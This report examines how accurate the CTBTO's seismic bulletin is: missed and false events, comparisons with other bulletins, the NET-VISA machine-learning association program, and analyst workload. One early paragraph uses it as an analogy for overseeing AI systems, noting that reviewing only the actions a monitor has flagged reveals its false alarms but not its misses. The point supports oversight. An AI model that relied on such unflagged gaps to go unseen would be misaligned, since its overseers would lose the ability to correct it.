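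The event had disappeared by SEL2, which came out about three hours later with more data, and it was also missing from SEL3. Wang and colleagues blame the wrong labels, but they do not trace the step at which GA dropped the event. Perhaps the mislabelled arrivals no longer fitted the event, or the new data allowed GA to build another event from some of the same signals, but this is a guess.

Analysts had evidently been correcting the same kind of labelling error for years at the station near La Paz in Bolivia. The correct label there for the first wave from this area is usually Pn, a P-wave that travels along the top of the Earth's mantle. Among the past events in the study, analysts had used this label for 1,913 arrivals at La Paz, while the software had used it for 130, or 7% as many. At two stations in Argentina, the software had used it 63% and 69% as often as the analysts. The area has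 no seismic array, which would have made the waves easier to label.

Analysts restored the event, and it entered the REB with all eight seismic stations. They could do so only because their work includes looking for events that are not on the list. If they had reviewed only SEL3, they might have judged every entry correctly and still issued a bulletin without the event, and their rejection rate would not have reflected the omission.

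Comparing SEL3 with SEL1 would have brought this event back to the analysts' attention. But more than half of SEL1 events are false, so the comparison would also bring back many events that GA correctly dropped. It would not find events that never appeared on any of the lists.

The same problem arises when people oversee an AI system by reviewing only the actions a monitoring program has flagged. The alarms they dismiss as false will show how often the program raises false alarms. To learn how often it misses something, they also have to examine actions it did not flag.

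## How accurate is the bulletin after the analysts have reviewed it?

The error rates in the last section were measured against the analysts' bulletin as if it were correct, so they don't include the analysts' own mistakes. To measure those, researchers have compared the bulletin with other earthquake bulletins, events with a known location, the work of a second team of analysts, and the results of a more sensitive way of finding signals. Their results range from 97% agreement on the larger events to a claim that the REB could be twice as long.

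### Comparison with bulletins from other networks

The International Seismological Centre (ISC) in England collects measurements from seismic networks around the world and publishes its own reviewed bulletin. Its analysts review events about two years after they occur so that late data can arrive. They review 3,500 to 5,000 events a month, including every event of magnitude 3.5 or above, and a different analyst then checks the month's results.

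Alamneh (2023), in *Quality assessment of the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, compared the REB with the ISC's bulletin for October 2020. The ISC's bulletin listed 3,431 events and the REB listed 2,652, not counting 39 infrasound events. They had 2,315 events in common, so the REB lacked 1,116 (33%) of the ISC's events and contained 337 with no match in the ISC's bulletin.

Much of that 33% probably comes from the stations rather than the analysts. The IMS will have at most 170 seismic stations worldwide, while the ISC also uses dense national networks. If a small earthquake in Peru reaches only two IMS primary stations, it cannot enter the REB however well the analysts work, even though dozens of nearby stations may record it. Nearly all the unmatched ISC events with a magnitude were in Latin America, and South America had no IMS seismic array when *International Data Centre* came out in 2012.

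Still, some of the missing events were fairly large. The ISC located one of magnitude 4.3 using 222 arrivals and another of magnitude 4.5 using 77. Five IMS stations contributed to each. If at least three of the five were primary stations with clear signals, the analysts could have built these events and may have overlooked them.

The REB also contains many events that other bulletins lack. Koch and Kebede (2010), in *The unique contribution of the IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin*, found that the number of events reported only by the IDC rose from just over 5,000 in 2004 to nearly 7,500 in 2006. Most were in remote or oceanic areas, and many were very deep. The IDC missed few events of significant magnitude, and it missed most of those because too few stations had recorded them. *Quality assessment of REB through comparison with NEIC bulletin* (2019) compared the REB with the bulletin of the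 US National Earthquake Information Center for September 2018. The REB had 2,976 events and the NEIC bulletin had 2,268, but only 1,444 matched, so neither is a complete list.

The bulletins agree much better on where the shared events happened. In October 2020, 95.3% of the locations were within one degree (about 111 kilometres) of each other, and only 0.35% were five degrees or more apart. *An Eye on Reviewed Event Bulletin Quality* (Koch, 2023) gives a preliminary figure of 90% within half a degree for the whole of 2020. This is good enough to identify the region, but not always to guide an inspection, because half a degree is about 56 kilometres and a circular inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of only 18 kilometres.

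Each bulletin also gives an error ellipse, the area that should contain the true location. In October 2020, the two ellipses overlapped for only 75.5% of the shared events. When they do not overlap, at least one must miss the true location. If each bulletin's ellipses contained the true location 90% of the time, at most 20% of the pairs could fail to overlap. Because 24.5% did not overlap, at least one bulletin understates its location errors.

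The comparison is not fully independent, because the ISC's database includes the IDC's solutions. An ISC analyst may therefore start from a mistake the IDC made.

### Events with a known location

A better test uses "ground truth", which here means events that seismologists have located to within five kilometres without relying on the REB. CTBTO staff and their collaborators looked for the ISC's ground-truth events for 2013 in the automatic SEL3 list, the analysts' LEB list, and a test list from NET-VISA.

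All three lists contained 93 of the events. Another 20 were in the LEB and the NET-VISA list but not in SEL3, and eight were only in the LEB, so the analysts had recovered at least 28 real events that SEL3 lacked. But NET-VISA found more of the ground-truth events than the LEB contained. Since it missed at least eight that the analysts had found, it must have found at least nine that they had missed. The true number may be much higher, because the published count of events that only NET-VISA found is also 93. That count could be a mistaken repeat of the number found in all three lists.

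NET-VISA had an advantage in this test because its list contained 62,487 events for the year, against 42,782 in the LEB, and a longer list will match more events by chance. Locating an event precisely enough to count as ground truth also normally requires stations close by, so these events provide little evidence of how well the analysts perform in the middle of an ocean.

Mines offer another kind of ground truth because their positions are known. *Testing the Reviewed Event Bulletin of the International Data Centre* uses hundreds of blasts at the Aitik copper mine in Sweden, all of which are in the REB. The distance between the mine and the REB's location for a blast directly measures the error. Because the blasts are explosions, they are more relevant to the treaty than another set of earthquakes would be.

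### A second team reviews the same days

In September 2024, the CTBTO tested its analysts by having an experienced team produce a second bulletin, the "baseline", for three days of data. The team worked independently and several weeks later. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, report how well the two agreed:

| | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All compared events |
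|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the baseline | | 63 | 169 | 238 |
| Events in the REB | | 62 | 172 | 251 |
| Baseline events also in the REB | at least 98% | 61 (96.8%) | 156 (92.3%) | 215 (90.3%) |
| REB events not in the baseline | at most 4% | 1 (1.6%) | 16 (9.3%) | 36 (14.3%) |

The poster gives 16.7% for the last figure, but 36 out of 251 is 14.3%.

For the larger events, the REB missed its target by one event. Across all events, the REB lacked about one in ten of those in the baseline, and the baseline lacked about one in seven of those in the REB. Saragiotis and colleagues argue that comparing bulletins at low magnitudes is not meaningful, because small events are so numerous, and suggest a threshold of 3.5 or 4.0. But disagreement at these magnitudes matters, because the treaty bans explosions small enough to produce them. An explosion of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock, with no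 attempt to hide it, can produce a magnitude of 3.5, and magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 0.25 to 0.4 kilotons. The comparison also left out events without a body-wave magnitude, such as those that only infrasound stations had recorded.

This test measures how consistent the analysts are rather than whether they are right. The second team found 215 of the REB's 251 events, or 86%. If it also found 86% of all the real events, there were about 278:

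238 × 251 / 215 ≈ 278

The two bulletins together contained 274 events. If the teams missed events independently and listed no false ones, only about four more would have escaped both. That estimate is probably far too low, because both teams had the same recordings, and a signal that is too weak for one analyst to see is probably too weak for another.

Analysts also disagree about the details of a single signal. *Generating Uncertainty Distributions for Seismic Signal Onset Times* (Peterson, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which different analysts chose different arrival times, and the same analyst did not always choose the same time when given the same data again. There is no record of the true times to settle such disagreements. Nolet, Simon and colleagues had several analysts time the same arrivals from 15 earthquakes, recorded by floating instruments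 in the Pacific. The standard error was 0.2 seconds for the clearest arrivals and larger for the others. A wave crossing the surface at 12 kilometres per second travels 2.4 kilometres in 0.2 seconds. The ocean is noisier than most IMS sites, so the errors of analysts in Vienna may well be smaller.

The IDC has an independent reviewer who can spot-check its work. CTBTO slides describe a tool that helps the reviewer by building a separate list of events every day and comparing it with the automatic lists and the REB. Kitov and Saragiotis explain in *Spot check of seismic and infrasound data and products at the IDC* that the tool uses past REB events as its reference. It can therefore reveal an event that doesn't fit the earlier record, but it may not expose a mistake analysts have been making for years. Analysts who learn the same rules and get feedback from the same senior colleagues may become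 more consistent without becoming more accurate.

In the 2024 test, seven national data centres, which analyse the monitoring data for their governments, supplied radionuclide reports for comparison with the IDC's, according to *Results of the Automated and Interactive Radionuclide Reports comparison*. Both sets of reports may contain the same mistake, so a stricter exercise would use prepared cases with a known answer. For example, the organisers could add scaled-down signals from a past explosion to an ordinary day's recordings and see whether analysts who had not been warned put the explosion in the bulletin.

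### Finding weak signals by their likeness to known ones

Two earthquakes in nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape at a distant station, even if one is much smaller. Waveform cross-correlation uses this likeness to find signals that the ordinary detector misses. It takes a few seconds of a well-recorded past event, the "master event", as a template, slides the template along new recordings, and calculates at each step how similar the two are:

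CC = sum of (template × recording) / √(sum of template² × sum of recording²)

The result, called the correlation coefficient, is 1 for identical shapes, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a shape turned upside down. With a template of 1, −2 and 1, a recording of 2, −3 and 2 gives 0.99, while a recording of 2, 3 and 2 gives −0.20. Multiplying either recording by ten doesn't change its coefficient, so a large earthquake can serve as a template for a small one.

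Real recordings of weak events match much less closely, because they are mostly noise. But noise alone gives an average coefficient of only a few hundredths at an array, so even a value of 0.2 can stand out. The software subtracts the known travel time from each arrival time to estimate when the event would have happened. If the estimates from three or more stations agree to within a few seconds, it lists a possible event.

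The method works only close to a master event, within roughly 50 kilometres according to Bobrov and colleagues. They found that 98.6% of the 250,000 shallow events then in the REB had another event within that distance. The method is therefore very useful for earthquakes, but it can't help with an explosion that has no earlier events nearby.

### How many of the extra events are real?

In three trials, analysts checked candidate events that cross-correlation had found and the existing lists lacked:

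| Data | New candidates | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks in China, 2008 | 71 | 40, mostly the best recorded | 37 |
| Aftershocks off Sumatra, 2012 | 2,763 | 250, chosen at random | 70 |
| Whole world, 1 September 2019 | 235 | 235 | 14 |

The 93% success rate in China comes from a single lead analyst, who started with the candidates that the most stations had recorded. The Sumatra sample is more informative because it was random. It contained 70 confirmed events, 88 candidates that failed the IDC's rules, and 92 that belonged to aftershocks already in the REB or to the shaking that followed them. Scaled up, the 70 confirmed events imply that about 750 aftershocks are missing from the REB, compared with the 1,181 it contains.

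Results like these led *International Data Centre* to state that the REB probably misses 50 to 70% of events. This wording is misleading because the percentages are relative to the number of events in the REB, not the total. In an earlier trial in the North Atlantic, for example, analysts confirmed 26 events beyond the 38 in the REB and counted this as 67%. Adding 50 to 70 events to a bulletin of 100 would mean the original had missed 33 to 41% of the new total. More recently, *Spatio-temporal evolution of low-magnitude seismicity* (Kitov, 2026) put the possible additions at 60 to 100%. It also lists more than 200 new events before a 2013 earthquake in the Sea of Okhotsk, in an area where the IDC had found none for over a year, but no analyst reviewed them.

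The 2019 trial had a very different result. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published it in Brogan (2020), *Review of IDC XSEL for Sept 1, 2019*. Cross-correlation produced 318 candidates for 1 September, of which 83 matched events on the existing lists. Brogan confirmed 80 of those 83, but only 14 of the 235 new candidates, or 5.9%. Even this count was generous, because it included some real events that the program had placed more than 1,000 kilometres from their true position. However, data from two stations were missing, which may have made some candidates harder to confirm.

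Part of the difference probably comes from where the software searched. After a large earthquake, small real events happen constantly within range of the templates. On an ordinary day, a worldwide search compares thousands of templates with recordings that are mostly noise, so more of the matches will be accidental. So the success rate from an aftershock sequence can't be applied to the whole bulletin. The people who ran the China and Sumatra trials were also developing the method and arguing for its adoption, while Brogan was checking someone else's list.

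Most of the confirmed events were very small. Of the 37 in China, 26 were below magnitude 3.5 and only two reached 4.0. But some of the events missed in the Sumatra trial should have been easy to find. Five aftershocks on the first day were missing from SEL3 even though all seven arrays in the trial had recorded them. The largest, at magnitude 4.95, came 13 minutes after the main earthquake. The researchers noticed these five in time to have analysts include them in the review. They later found another 11 aftershocks, recorded by six or seven of the arrays, that were missing from the finished REB. They warn that a state could exploit this weakness by setting off an explosion during a large aftershock sequence.

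### When the reviewers' decisions serve as the truth

The IDC uses analysts' work both to tune its programs and to judge them. Many of NET-VISA's settings, for example, come from the LEB, and the IDC then scores the program's output against the REB. If analysts regularly overlook a certain kind of event, the program may learn to overlook it too, without lowering its score. In *Understanding the uncertainties in phase pick labels using neural networks*, Park, Chen and Delbridge (2024) similarly assume that neural networks trained on analysts' arrival times inherit the analysts' errors and biases. They use a large set of such networks to imitate 300 analysts timing the same signals.

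Scoring against the REB can also lower a program's score for finding real events that the REB missed. Suppose that 170 detectable events occur and the REB contains 100 of them. A program that lists exactly those 170 has made no mistakes, but scoring it against the REB would count 70 false alarms and give it a precision of only 59%. The same gap would make the existing software look better than it is. If SEL3 contains 70 of the REB's 100 events, its recall appears to be 70%, but it has found only 41% of the 170. These figures use the upper end of the 50 to 70% estimate, so the true distortion may be much smaller, especially for larger events.

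Human review has a similar problem when analysts judge candidates from a more sensitive method. The IDC's rules require that an analyst be able to see the signal in the standard processed recording, but cross-correlation can find signals too weak to see there. *International Data Centre* therefore calls the rejected candidates "bogus" only in the sense that they fail the IDC's rules. Some may be real earthquakes. But a developer could excuse almost any false alarm by claiming that the analysts cannot see the evidence, and that claim is hard to disprove.

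Recordings from nearby stations outside the IMS can settle some of these cases. In the 2019 trial, Brogan looked for such recordings when a candidate had only one or two convincing signals, and most of the 14 new events he confirmed were of this kind. The same approach would work for many of the disputed events in well-monitored regions, though it takes far more time than an ordinary review. For a small event under a remote ocean, there may be no other recordings.

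## What changed when a machine-learning system was added?

Since January 2018, analysts in Vienna have checked extra events from NET-VISA, a program that learns from their past decisions. They still start by reviewing SEL3, the automatic list that Global Association (GA) produces. NET-VISA misses fewer than half as many real events as GA, but reviewing its extra events as well as SEL3 has given the analysts more work. In 2025, member states agreed that NET-VISA should replace GA.

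### A model that runs from events to arrivals

GA starts with the arrivals and groups them by rules. NET-VISA models how events produce arrivals, as waves travel outwards and stations detect some of them. Arora and colleagues, who began the project in 2009, set the model's average rate at about 4.6 events an hour, most of them small. In the model, events are more likely where earthquakes have happened before.

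An event can produce up to 14 kinds of wave. For each kind and each station, the model gives the chance of a detection, which depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. It also gives the typical errors in the measured time, direction and slowness. Many arrivals don't come directly from an event, so the model includes the rate at which each station detects noise and a separate category for coda arrivals, the extra detections that follow a strong wave while the shaking dies away.

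The program combines these parts using Bayes' rule:

probability of the events, given the arrivals ∝ probability of the events × probability of the arrivals, given the events

The system searches for the set of events that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. It lists only that set, so an analyst can't see from the list whether another set scored almost as high.

Every week, the program recalculates the typical errors in time, direction, slowness and signal strength from the latest 60 days of the LEB. If waves start to reach a station later than predicted, the model soon adjusts for the delay. The map of past earthquakes, which comes from ten years of the ISC's data, stays the same from week to week. The settings for hydroacoustic and infrasound stations are also fixed, because there are too few past events to relearn them every week.

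### Scoring an event

NET-VISA scores each possible event by comparing two explanations of the same arrivals. Either the event caused them, or there was no event and they are noise or coda. The score is the probability of the first explanation divided by the probability of the second.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Three stations recorded arrivals that fit a possible event, and two recorded nothing.

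| Evidence | Chance if the event is real | Chance if it is not | Factor | Logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event of this size at this time and place | | | 1/100,000 | −11.5 |
| Fitting arrival at station A | 80% | 0.4% | 200 | 5.3 |
| Fitting arrival at station B | 60% | 0.4% | 150 | 5.0 |
| Fitting arrival at station C | 20% | 0.4% | 50 | 3.9 |
| No arrival at station D | 10% | about 100% | 0.1 | −2.3 |
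| No arrival at station E | 50% | about 100% | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | −0.3 |

The three arrivals alone would give a score of 15, so the event would look real. But stations D and E, which had 90% and 50% chances of detecting it, recorded nothing, and that lowers the score to 0.75. NET-VISA discards events that score below 1 (a logarithm below zero), so it would discard this one. If station D had recorded a matching arrival, the score would have been about 1,700.

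The program can't score every possible set of events, so it improves its list step by step. A "birth" move treats arrivals as P-waves and proposes events that could have caused them. The program alternates between two improvements. One reassigns arrivals to the events that explain them best. The other tries 100 random changes to an event's position and time, within 2 degrees of latitude and longitude, 100 kilometres of depth and 5 seconds, and keeps the best. A "death" move then removes the events that score below 1.

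NET-VISA uses the same arrivals as GA. If the detector at a station missed a wave, NET-VISA can't recover it.

### From a 27-hour trial to daily use

The CTBTO introduced the program slowly. *Results of a New Automatic Association System for Waveform Data Analysis* (2017) explains that the organisation's role and international context call for caution when replacing "a key piece of the automatic processing".

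In an early trial, analysts reviewed NET-VISA's list for 27 hours of data alongside SEL3. It missed fewer real events than SEL3, and its events had arrivals from more stations. Arora and colleagues then tested the program on seven days of data outside its training set, and it missed about 60% fewer events than GA without listing more false ones.

In a much larger test covering all of 2013, CTBTO staff and their collaborators simulated all three automatic lists and the requests for data from auxiliary stations. NET-VISA's final list was 15% longer than SEL3. It contained more of the REB's events, and a smaller share of its own events were missing from the REB.

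Two analysts then checked NET-VISA's proposals in two small tests. In the first, they reviewed 116 proposed events from three days, none of which were in the finished LEB. They judged 42 of the events real enough to add, and six of those met the REB's stricter standard. The second test covered five days and left out the events that analysts had found by scanning, to see whether NET-VISA would find them too. The analysts judged 75 of 177 proposals real, including 33 that met the REB's standard.

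NET-VISA began running alongside GA in July 2017. At first it used data only from the primary seismic stations, and two analysts tried it out. All analysts have used it for data from 1 January 2018 onwards, and in June 2018 it began to use the same arrivals as SEL3, including those from hydroacoustic, infrasound and auxiliary seismic stations. Analysts finish reviewing SEL3 before they see NET-VISA's additional events. This order protects the bulletin if the new program fails, but analysts still have to work through all of GA's false events first.

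### More events found, and more work

The IDC compared both lists with the REB from July 2018 to July 2019. The first two rows below give its results, and the others are derived from them.

| | GA's list | NET-VISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of REB events on the list (overlap) | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Share of the list not in the REB (inconsistency) | 55.90% | 52.54% |
| Events listed for every 100 in the REB | 158 | 182 |
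| Listed events with no match in the REB | 88 | 96 |
| REB events missing from the list | 30 | 14 |

NET-VISA missed 55% fewer events, which is close to the result from the original seven-day test. A smaller percentage of the events on its list were unmatched, but the list was longer, so it contained slightly more unmatched events in total.

The comparison probably overstates NET-VISA's advantage a little. Analysts were already using its suggestions, so some events were in the REB only because NET-VISA had proposed them. Each of these counted as a success for NET-VISA and a miss for GA. But analysts also started from GA's list, which may have raised GA's score. NET-VISA also did better than GA in the 2013 run, which avoids the first problem because NET-VISA had no part in that year's bulletin.

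To see how the program affected the finished bulletin, IDC staff compared three periods of 1,200 days each, two before January 2018 and one after. They left out the first two weeks of that month because of a long aftershock sequence. In the last period, the LEB had 4.6% more events than before, or six to seven more a day, and the number of events found by scanning, which includes those from NET-VISA, rose by 17.9%. The two increases are roughly consistent, because if scanning supplies between a fifth and a quarter of the LEB, a 17.9% rise in scanned events would make the whole bulletin about 3 to 4% longer.

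A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as more earthquakes, better stations or a change in how analysts work. The earlier of the two periods without NET-VISA gives some idea of how much the numbers vary anyway. SEL3 also became shorter after 2018 while the LEB did not, which is hard to explain by an increase in earthquakes. But 4.6% is a small change to detect with such a comparison. The IDC could have got a much clearer answer by switching off NET-VISA's suggestions on randomly chosen days and comparing the bulletins.

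The before-and-after study concluded that the additional real events from NET-VISA had increased analysts' workload. Analysts also had to reject its false proposals, which made up around 60% of the total in the two small tests. NET-VISA's developers had expected it to make analysts more productive and leave them more time for difficult cases.

Replacing GA with NET-VISA, rather than adding to it, would very likely save analysts time. For every 100 events in the REB, they would reject about seven more false events than they do with SEL3, but they would have about 17 fewer real events missing from the list to find themselves, and building an event from scattered signals takes longer than rejecting a false one. NET-VISA's events also tend to include more of the right stations, so they may need less correction.

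### Counting a miss as ten false alarms

The IDC tried several periods of data for the system to learn from and chose 60 days, which gave the lowest weighted total of missed events and false alarms. It judged a missed event to be ten times as bad as a false alarm and weighted the errors accordingly.

On this measure, the 2018–19 results give GA a cost of 391 for every 100 REB events, and NET-VISA a cost of 232:

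GA: 10 × 30.25 + 88 ≈ 391

NET-VISA: 10 × 13.64 + 96 ≈ 232

That is an improvement of 41%. If both errors counted equally, the totals would be about 119 and 109, an improvement of only 8%. NET-VISA does better under both weightings, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the relative weight given to each error.

The ratio also sets how much extra work is acceptable. At ten to one, a change that finds one more real event is worth making if it adds fewer than ten false ones. In the two small tests, analysts still had to check every event NET-VISA proposed, but there were fewer than two false events for each real one, well below that limit.

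Missing a nuclear test would be far more than ten times as bad as wasting a few minutes on a false alarm, while missing a small aftershock does little harm. The measure gives both misses the same weight, and nearly all the events in the calculation are earthquakes. A program could therefore improve its score by finding more aftershocks while becoming no better, or even slightly worse, at finding explosions.

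### Could it miss an explosion where earthquakes never happen?

NET-VISA assigns a higher probability to an event in a place with many past earthquakes. A state planning a secret test might choose a place with none, and the program might then attribute the arrivals from a real explosion to coincidence.

The model has a safeguard against this. Arora and colleagues calculate the probability of each location as:

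0.001 × an even spread over the whole Earth + 0.999 × the pattern of past events

The first term keeps the probability above zero everywhere. Far from any past event, the probability is about a thousandth of what it would be if events were spread evenly. This lowers the logarithm of the score by 6.9, which one or two good arrivals could offset in the worked example.

CTBTO staff also cite North Korea's third nuclear test, which was part of the full-year run because it took place in 2013. NET-VISA gave it a score of 821.5, to which its location contributed −12.7. These numbers only make sense together if they are logarithms. Location scores in that run ranged from −4.4 to −23.8, so the test would have scored about 810 even in the least likely location.

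This is good evidence that NET-VISA would list an explosion that many stations record clearly, wherever it happened, but weak evidence about a small explosion that only three or four stations record. The best and worst location scores in the 2013 run differ by 19.4, about as much as four arrivals contribute in the worked example. A difference that large could easily remove a small event from the list. The North Korean site's score was not extreme but was in the better half of the range, perhaps because the country had already tested there twice.

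A more useful test would be to remove the arrivals from past explosions one at a time, with the location probability set to its minimum, until NET-VISA dropped the event. Running GA on the same arrivals would show whether NET-VISA did any worse.

Judged by eye, maps of the LEB show more events after 2018 in regions with few earthquakes, which suggests that NET-VISA does find events there. A related research program, SIG-VISA, which also favours places with past earthquakes, provides a small direct test. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) tested it on 24 events in the western United States that had no known earlier event within 50 kilometres. At the same precision, SIG-VISA and SEL3 each found six of the 24. At a more sensitive setting, SIG-VISA found six that every other list based on IMS data had missed. These results are reassuring, but 24 events is a small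 sample.

SIG-VISA works directly from the recordings, so it can use waves too weak to trigger the detector. Where there are past events nearby, it predicts the detailed shape of the waves, much as cross-correlation does, and elsewhere it uses a simpler outline. In a two-week test after a 2008 earthquake in Nevada, it found 19.3% of the events that dense local networks had recorded. SEL3 contained 6.4% at the same precision, and the analysts' LEB 9%. The gain may be overstated, because Moore and Russell give the whole of 2008 as the training period, which would include the two test weeks. The method needed 840 processor cores for 48 hours to analyse two weeks of data from one region. It was still at the research stage in 2020.

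NET-VISA's treatment of depth may be a more practical concern than its treatment of location. Unlike GA, NET-VISA assumes that events are equally likely at every depth down to 700 kilometres. Above magnitude 4, it lists many more events than GA at depths of 100 to 300 kilometres, without a matching rise in the LEB. Placing a shallow explosion that deep would be a serious error because it would make the event look natural. Analysts check the depth and should correct any error, but member states can use the automatic lists before any analyst has seen them.

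### Replacing Global Association

*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 the IDC was testing a version of NET-VISA that could produce the whole sequence of automatic lists. As long as GA's early lists trigger the requests to auxiliary stations, NET-VISA may lack auxiliary data for events that only it would have found.

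Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts still worried an error during the weekly retraining could interrupt the IDC's operations. They therefore trained a version on about ten years of data, with settings meant to stay in use for a year or more. In a test on eight weeks of data, its overlap with the LEB rose from 77% to 78%. A combined error measure, which again counts misses about ten times as heavily as false alarms, fell from 0.233 to 0.228. Since misses alone fell by a percentage point, the smaller drop in the combined measure suggests that false alarms increased. The main reason to use the long-term version is therefore its stability.

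Stability is a disadvantage when the stations change. During 2025, the CTBTO worked on or completed major equipment replacements at 30 seismic and infrasound stations. A model retrained every week can adjust to a new instrument within about two months, while one trained on ten years of data may keep interpreting signals as if the old instrument were still in place. But weekly retraining would also make the model pick up analysts' mistakes faster, while ten years of data would dilute them.

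In 2025, 16 years after the project began, Working Group B, the body in which member states discuss verification, approved the long-term version as the new starting point for analysts' review. Its experts had looked at six presentations on the plan to swap the two programs. The switch may not have happened yet. Shashkin and colleagues described NET-VISA's events in September 2025 as additions to the Standard Event Lists, and the CTBTO's annual report, published in June 2026, records the approval but does not report that GA has been retired. The CTBTO's *Online Technical Meeting on SHI Software at the IDC* (2026), held the same month, also covered NET-VISA.

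The IDC is also rebuilding much of the software around it. Arnal, Zachar and colleagues write in *Progress on the modernization of the IDC seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data* that after more than 20 years, the old code is brittle, expensive to maintain and increasingly hard to update. The program in which analysts view and edit events depends on technology that modern operating systems no longer support. Its replacement builds on open-source software from the United States. Up to July 2025, 25 national data centres gave feedback on test versions. Arnal and colleagues expect development to continue until 2028.

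The IDC is also evaluating a new program for locating events, LocOO3D, which can use a three-dimensional model of wave speeds inside the Earth. The CTBTO (2026) reports that national data centres were due to test it in 2026 together with the new analyst software. If the new association program, locator and analyst software all enter service within a few years, a later change in the error rates will be hard to trace to any one of them. The IDC could avoid this by running GA in the background for a while after the switch, so that the two lists can still be compared.

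## Can human review keep up with the number of events?

The analysts in Vienna keep up, but only with outside help. Between June 1999 and May 2023, the final automatic list contained an average of 145 events a day. Analysts saved about 108 a day in the LEB, 87 of which also met the standard for the REB. Qorbani and colleagues, who work in the unit that reviews the events, report that the number of events has grown significantly while the number of analysts has risen only slightly. In 2023, they estimated that associate analysts could handle 55% of the workload and lead analysts another 25%, which left at least 20% beyond the unit's capacity. The unit often needed two external helpers to issue the bulletins on time.

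### How long a day of data takes

*The waveform analyst workload paradox* (Pearce, 2015), a conference poster from inside the CTBTO, reports that analysts took 1.5 hours to make the first pass through one hour of SEL3 events in 2003, and more than three hours in 2014. At the 2014 rate, a full day of events takes more than 72 hours of work, or nine eight-hour shifts, which is roughly half an hour for each of the about 145 events on the list. These figures don't include the search for missed events, the lead analyst's review or the final quality check.

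Nine shifts for each day of data make 63 a week, which would take about 13 people working five days each. The 2023 estimate implies about ten people, if two helpers make up a missing fifth of the staff needed. Perhaps analysts have become faster since 2014, or the helpers don't cover the whole gap. In either case, the review depends on a small group, so it would make a noticeable difference if a few people left or fell ill at the same time.

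The growth in events explains only part of the extra time. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre marks the 100,000th event*, the IDC began distributing its bulletins in February 2000 and the REB reached its 100,000th event in July 2004, which is about 60 events a day. By October 2020, the REB had 87 a day, around 40% more. But the first pass took twice as long after only 11 years, so each event probably takes longer than it used to.

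Pearce attributes the increase to the growing number of stations and the introduction of infrasound. When more stations record an event, analysts have more arrivals to check. Pearce's *Trends in Waveform Data Processing and Analysis at the International Data Centre* (2015) also finds that analysts were adding substantially more signals by hand at the primary arrays than in 2005, and correcting the times of a growing share of the automatic detections.

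In the first half of 2012, the IDC gave analysts all the data from the auxiliary seismic stations, instead of only the segments the software had requested. The analysts then added far more signals by hand. Pearce takes this as a sign that the software doesn't always request the right segments. The increase also means that the workload depends partly on how much data the analysts see, because they will usually find something to add.

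### Why better software can mean more work

Analysts are the CTBTO's most numerous specialists and their work is its most expensive, so Pearce considers reducing the number needed an important long-term goal. But if new software lists more events, analysts have more to review, whether the extra events are real or false. The software reduces their work only if it saves more time elsewhere, for example by measuring arrival times so accurately that nobody has to correct them. Pearce therefore recommended tuning the settings for each station and improving the timing and association of signals, rather than introducing programs designed to build more events.

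NET-VISA adds events to the list that analysts review, and it later increased their workload, much as this argument implies. But the argument is weaker for real events that analysts would have found anyway, because correcting an event the software has listed should be quicker than building it from nothing. The added work comes from false events and from real ones that analysts would otherwise have missed. The system is meant to find those missed events, so a longer review can be a sign that the software is working better.

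The CTBTO seems unlikely to hire enough analysts to match the load in the near future. It reports that in late 2025 its member states adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it can pay for.

### Ten days or two

The IDC aims to issue each day's REB within ten days. The bulletin for 23 July 2004 came out seven days later, and the CTBTO stated then that every bulletin met the deadline. It doesn't seem to have published a more recent figure for how often bulletins are on time. Once the treaty is in force, the target will be two days. According to Coyne and colleagues, the deadlines for IDC products partly reflect the timetable for on-site inspections.

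Shortening the deadline from ten days to two would leave much less room for delay, with the same number of events to review. The final automatic list takes six hours, so analysts would have at most 42 hours for the first pass, the search for missed events, the second review and the quality check. The IDC doesn't normally operate around the clock. Saturday's events can wait until Monday under the ten-day deadline, but the shorter one would make Saturday's bulletin due by the end of Monday, and many analysts would have to work at weekends.

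The two-day target also requires more spare capacity. Suppose the analysts can review 120 events a day and 100 normally arrive. If 500 arrive on one day, the analysts need a little over four days to review them, even if they put everything else aside. They could still meet a ten-day deadline, but with spare capacity for only 20 events a day, they would take about 20 days to clear the backlog. Meeting a two-day deadline would require at least twice as many analysts for that day's events alone.

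### What a great earthquake does to the queue

The largest surges come from aftershocks. The 2004 earthquake off Sumatra and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake off Japan both produced clear peaks in the IDC's yearly totals. The CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* reports about 800 aftershocks from the Tohoku earthquake on the first day, 11 March, and roughly 10,000 over the following months. The IMS detected 44,761 seismic events in all of 2011. If most of the aftershocks came within three months, they averaged about 110 a day, compared with about 95 from the rest of the world, and more than doubled the analysts' load during that period.

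According to the CTBTO's *2011 Annual Report*, analysts and other staff worked "day and night" and analysed data daily for several weeks. The earthquake had also caused the accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, so the IDC had to deal with radioactive particles in about 1,600 air samples while the aftershocks continued. The report calls the analysis timely but gives no figures for how long the seismic bulletins took. Its lessons include the need for special staffing arrangements in exceptional cases and for better seismic tools.

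Hiring more analysts would not solve the problem alone, because the automatic lists also get worse during a surge. *Recovery of the largest aftershock sequences using waveform cross correlation*, by Kitov and Saragiotis, covers the first week after earthquakes in Japan (2011), Nepal (2015), Chile (2015) and Papua New Guinea (2018). Analysts had to build 23% of the REB events from scratch in the Japanese sequence and 38% in the Chilean one. They also rejected thousands of false events.

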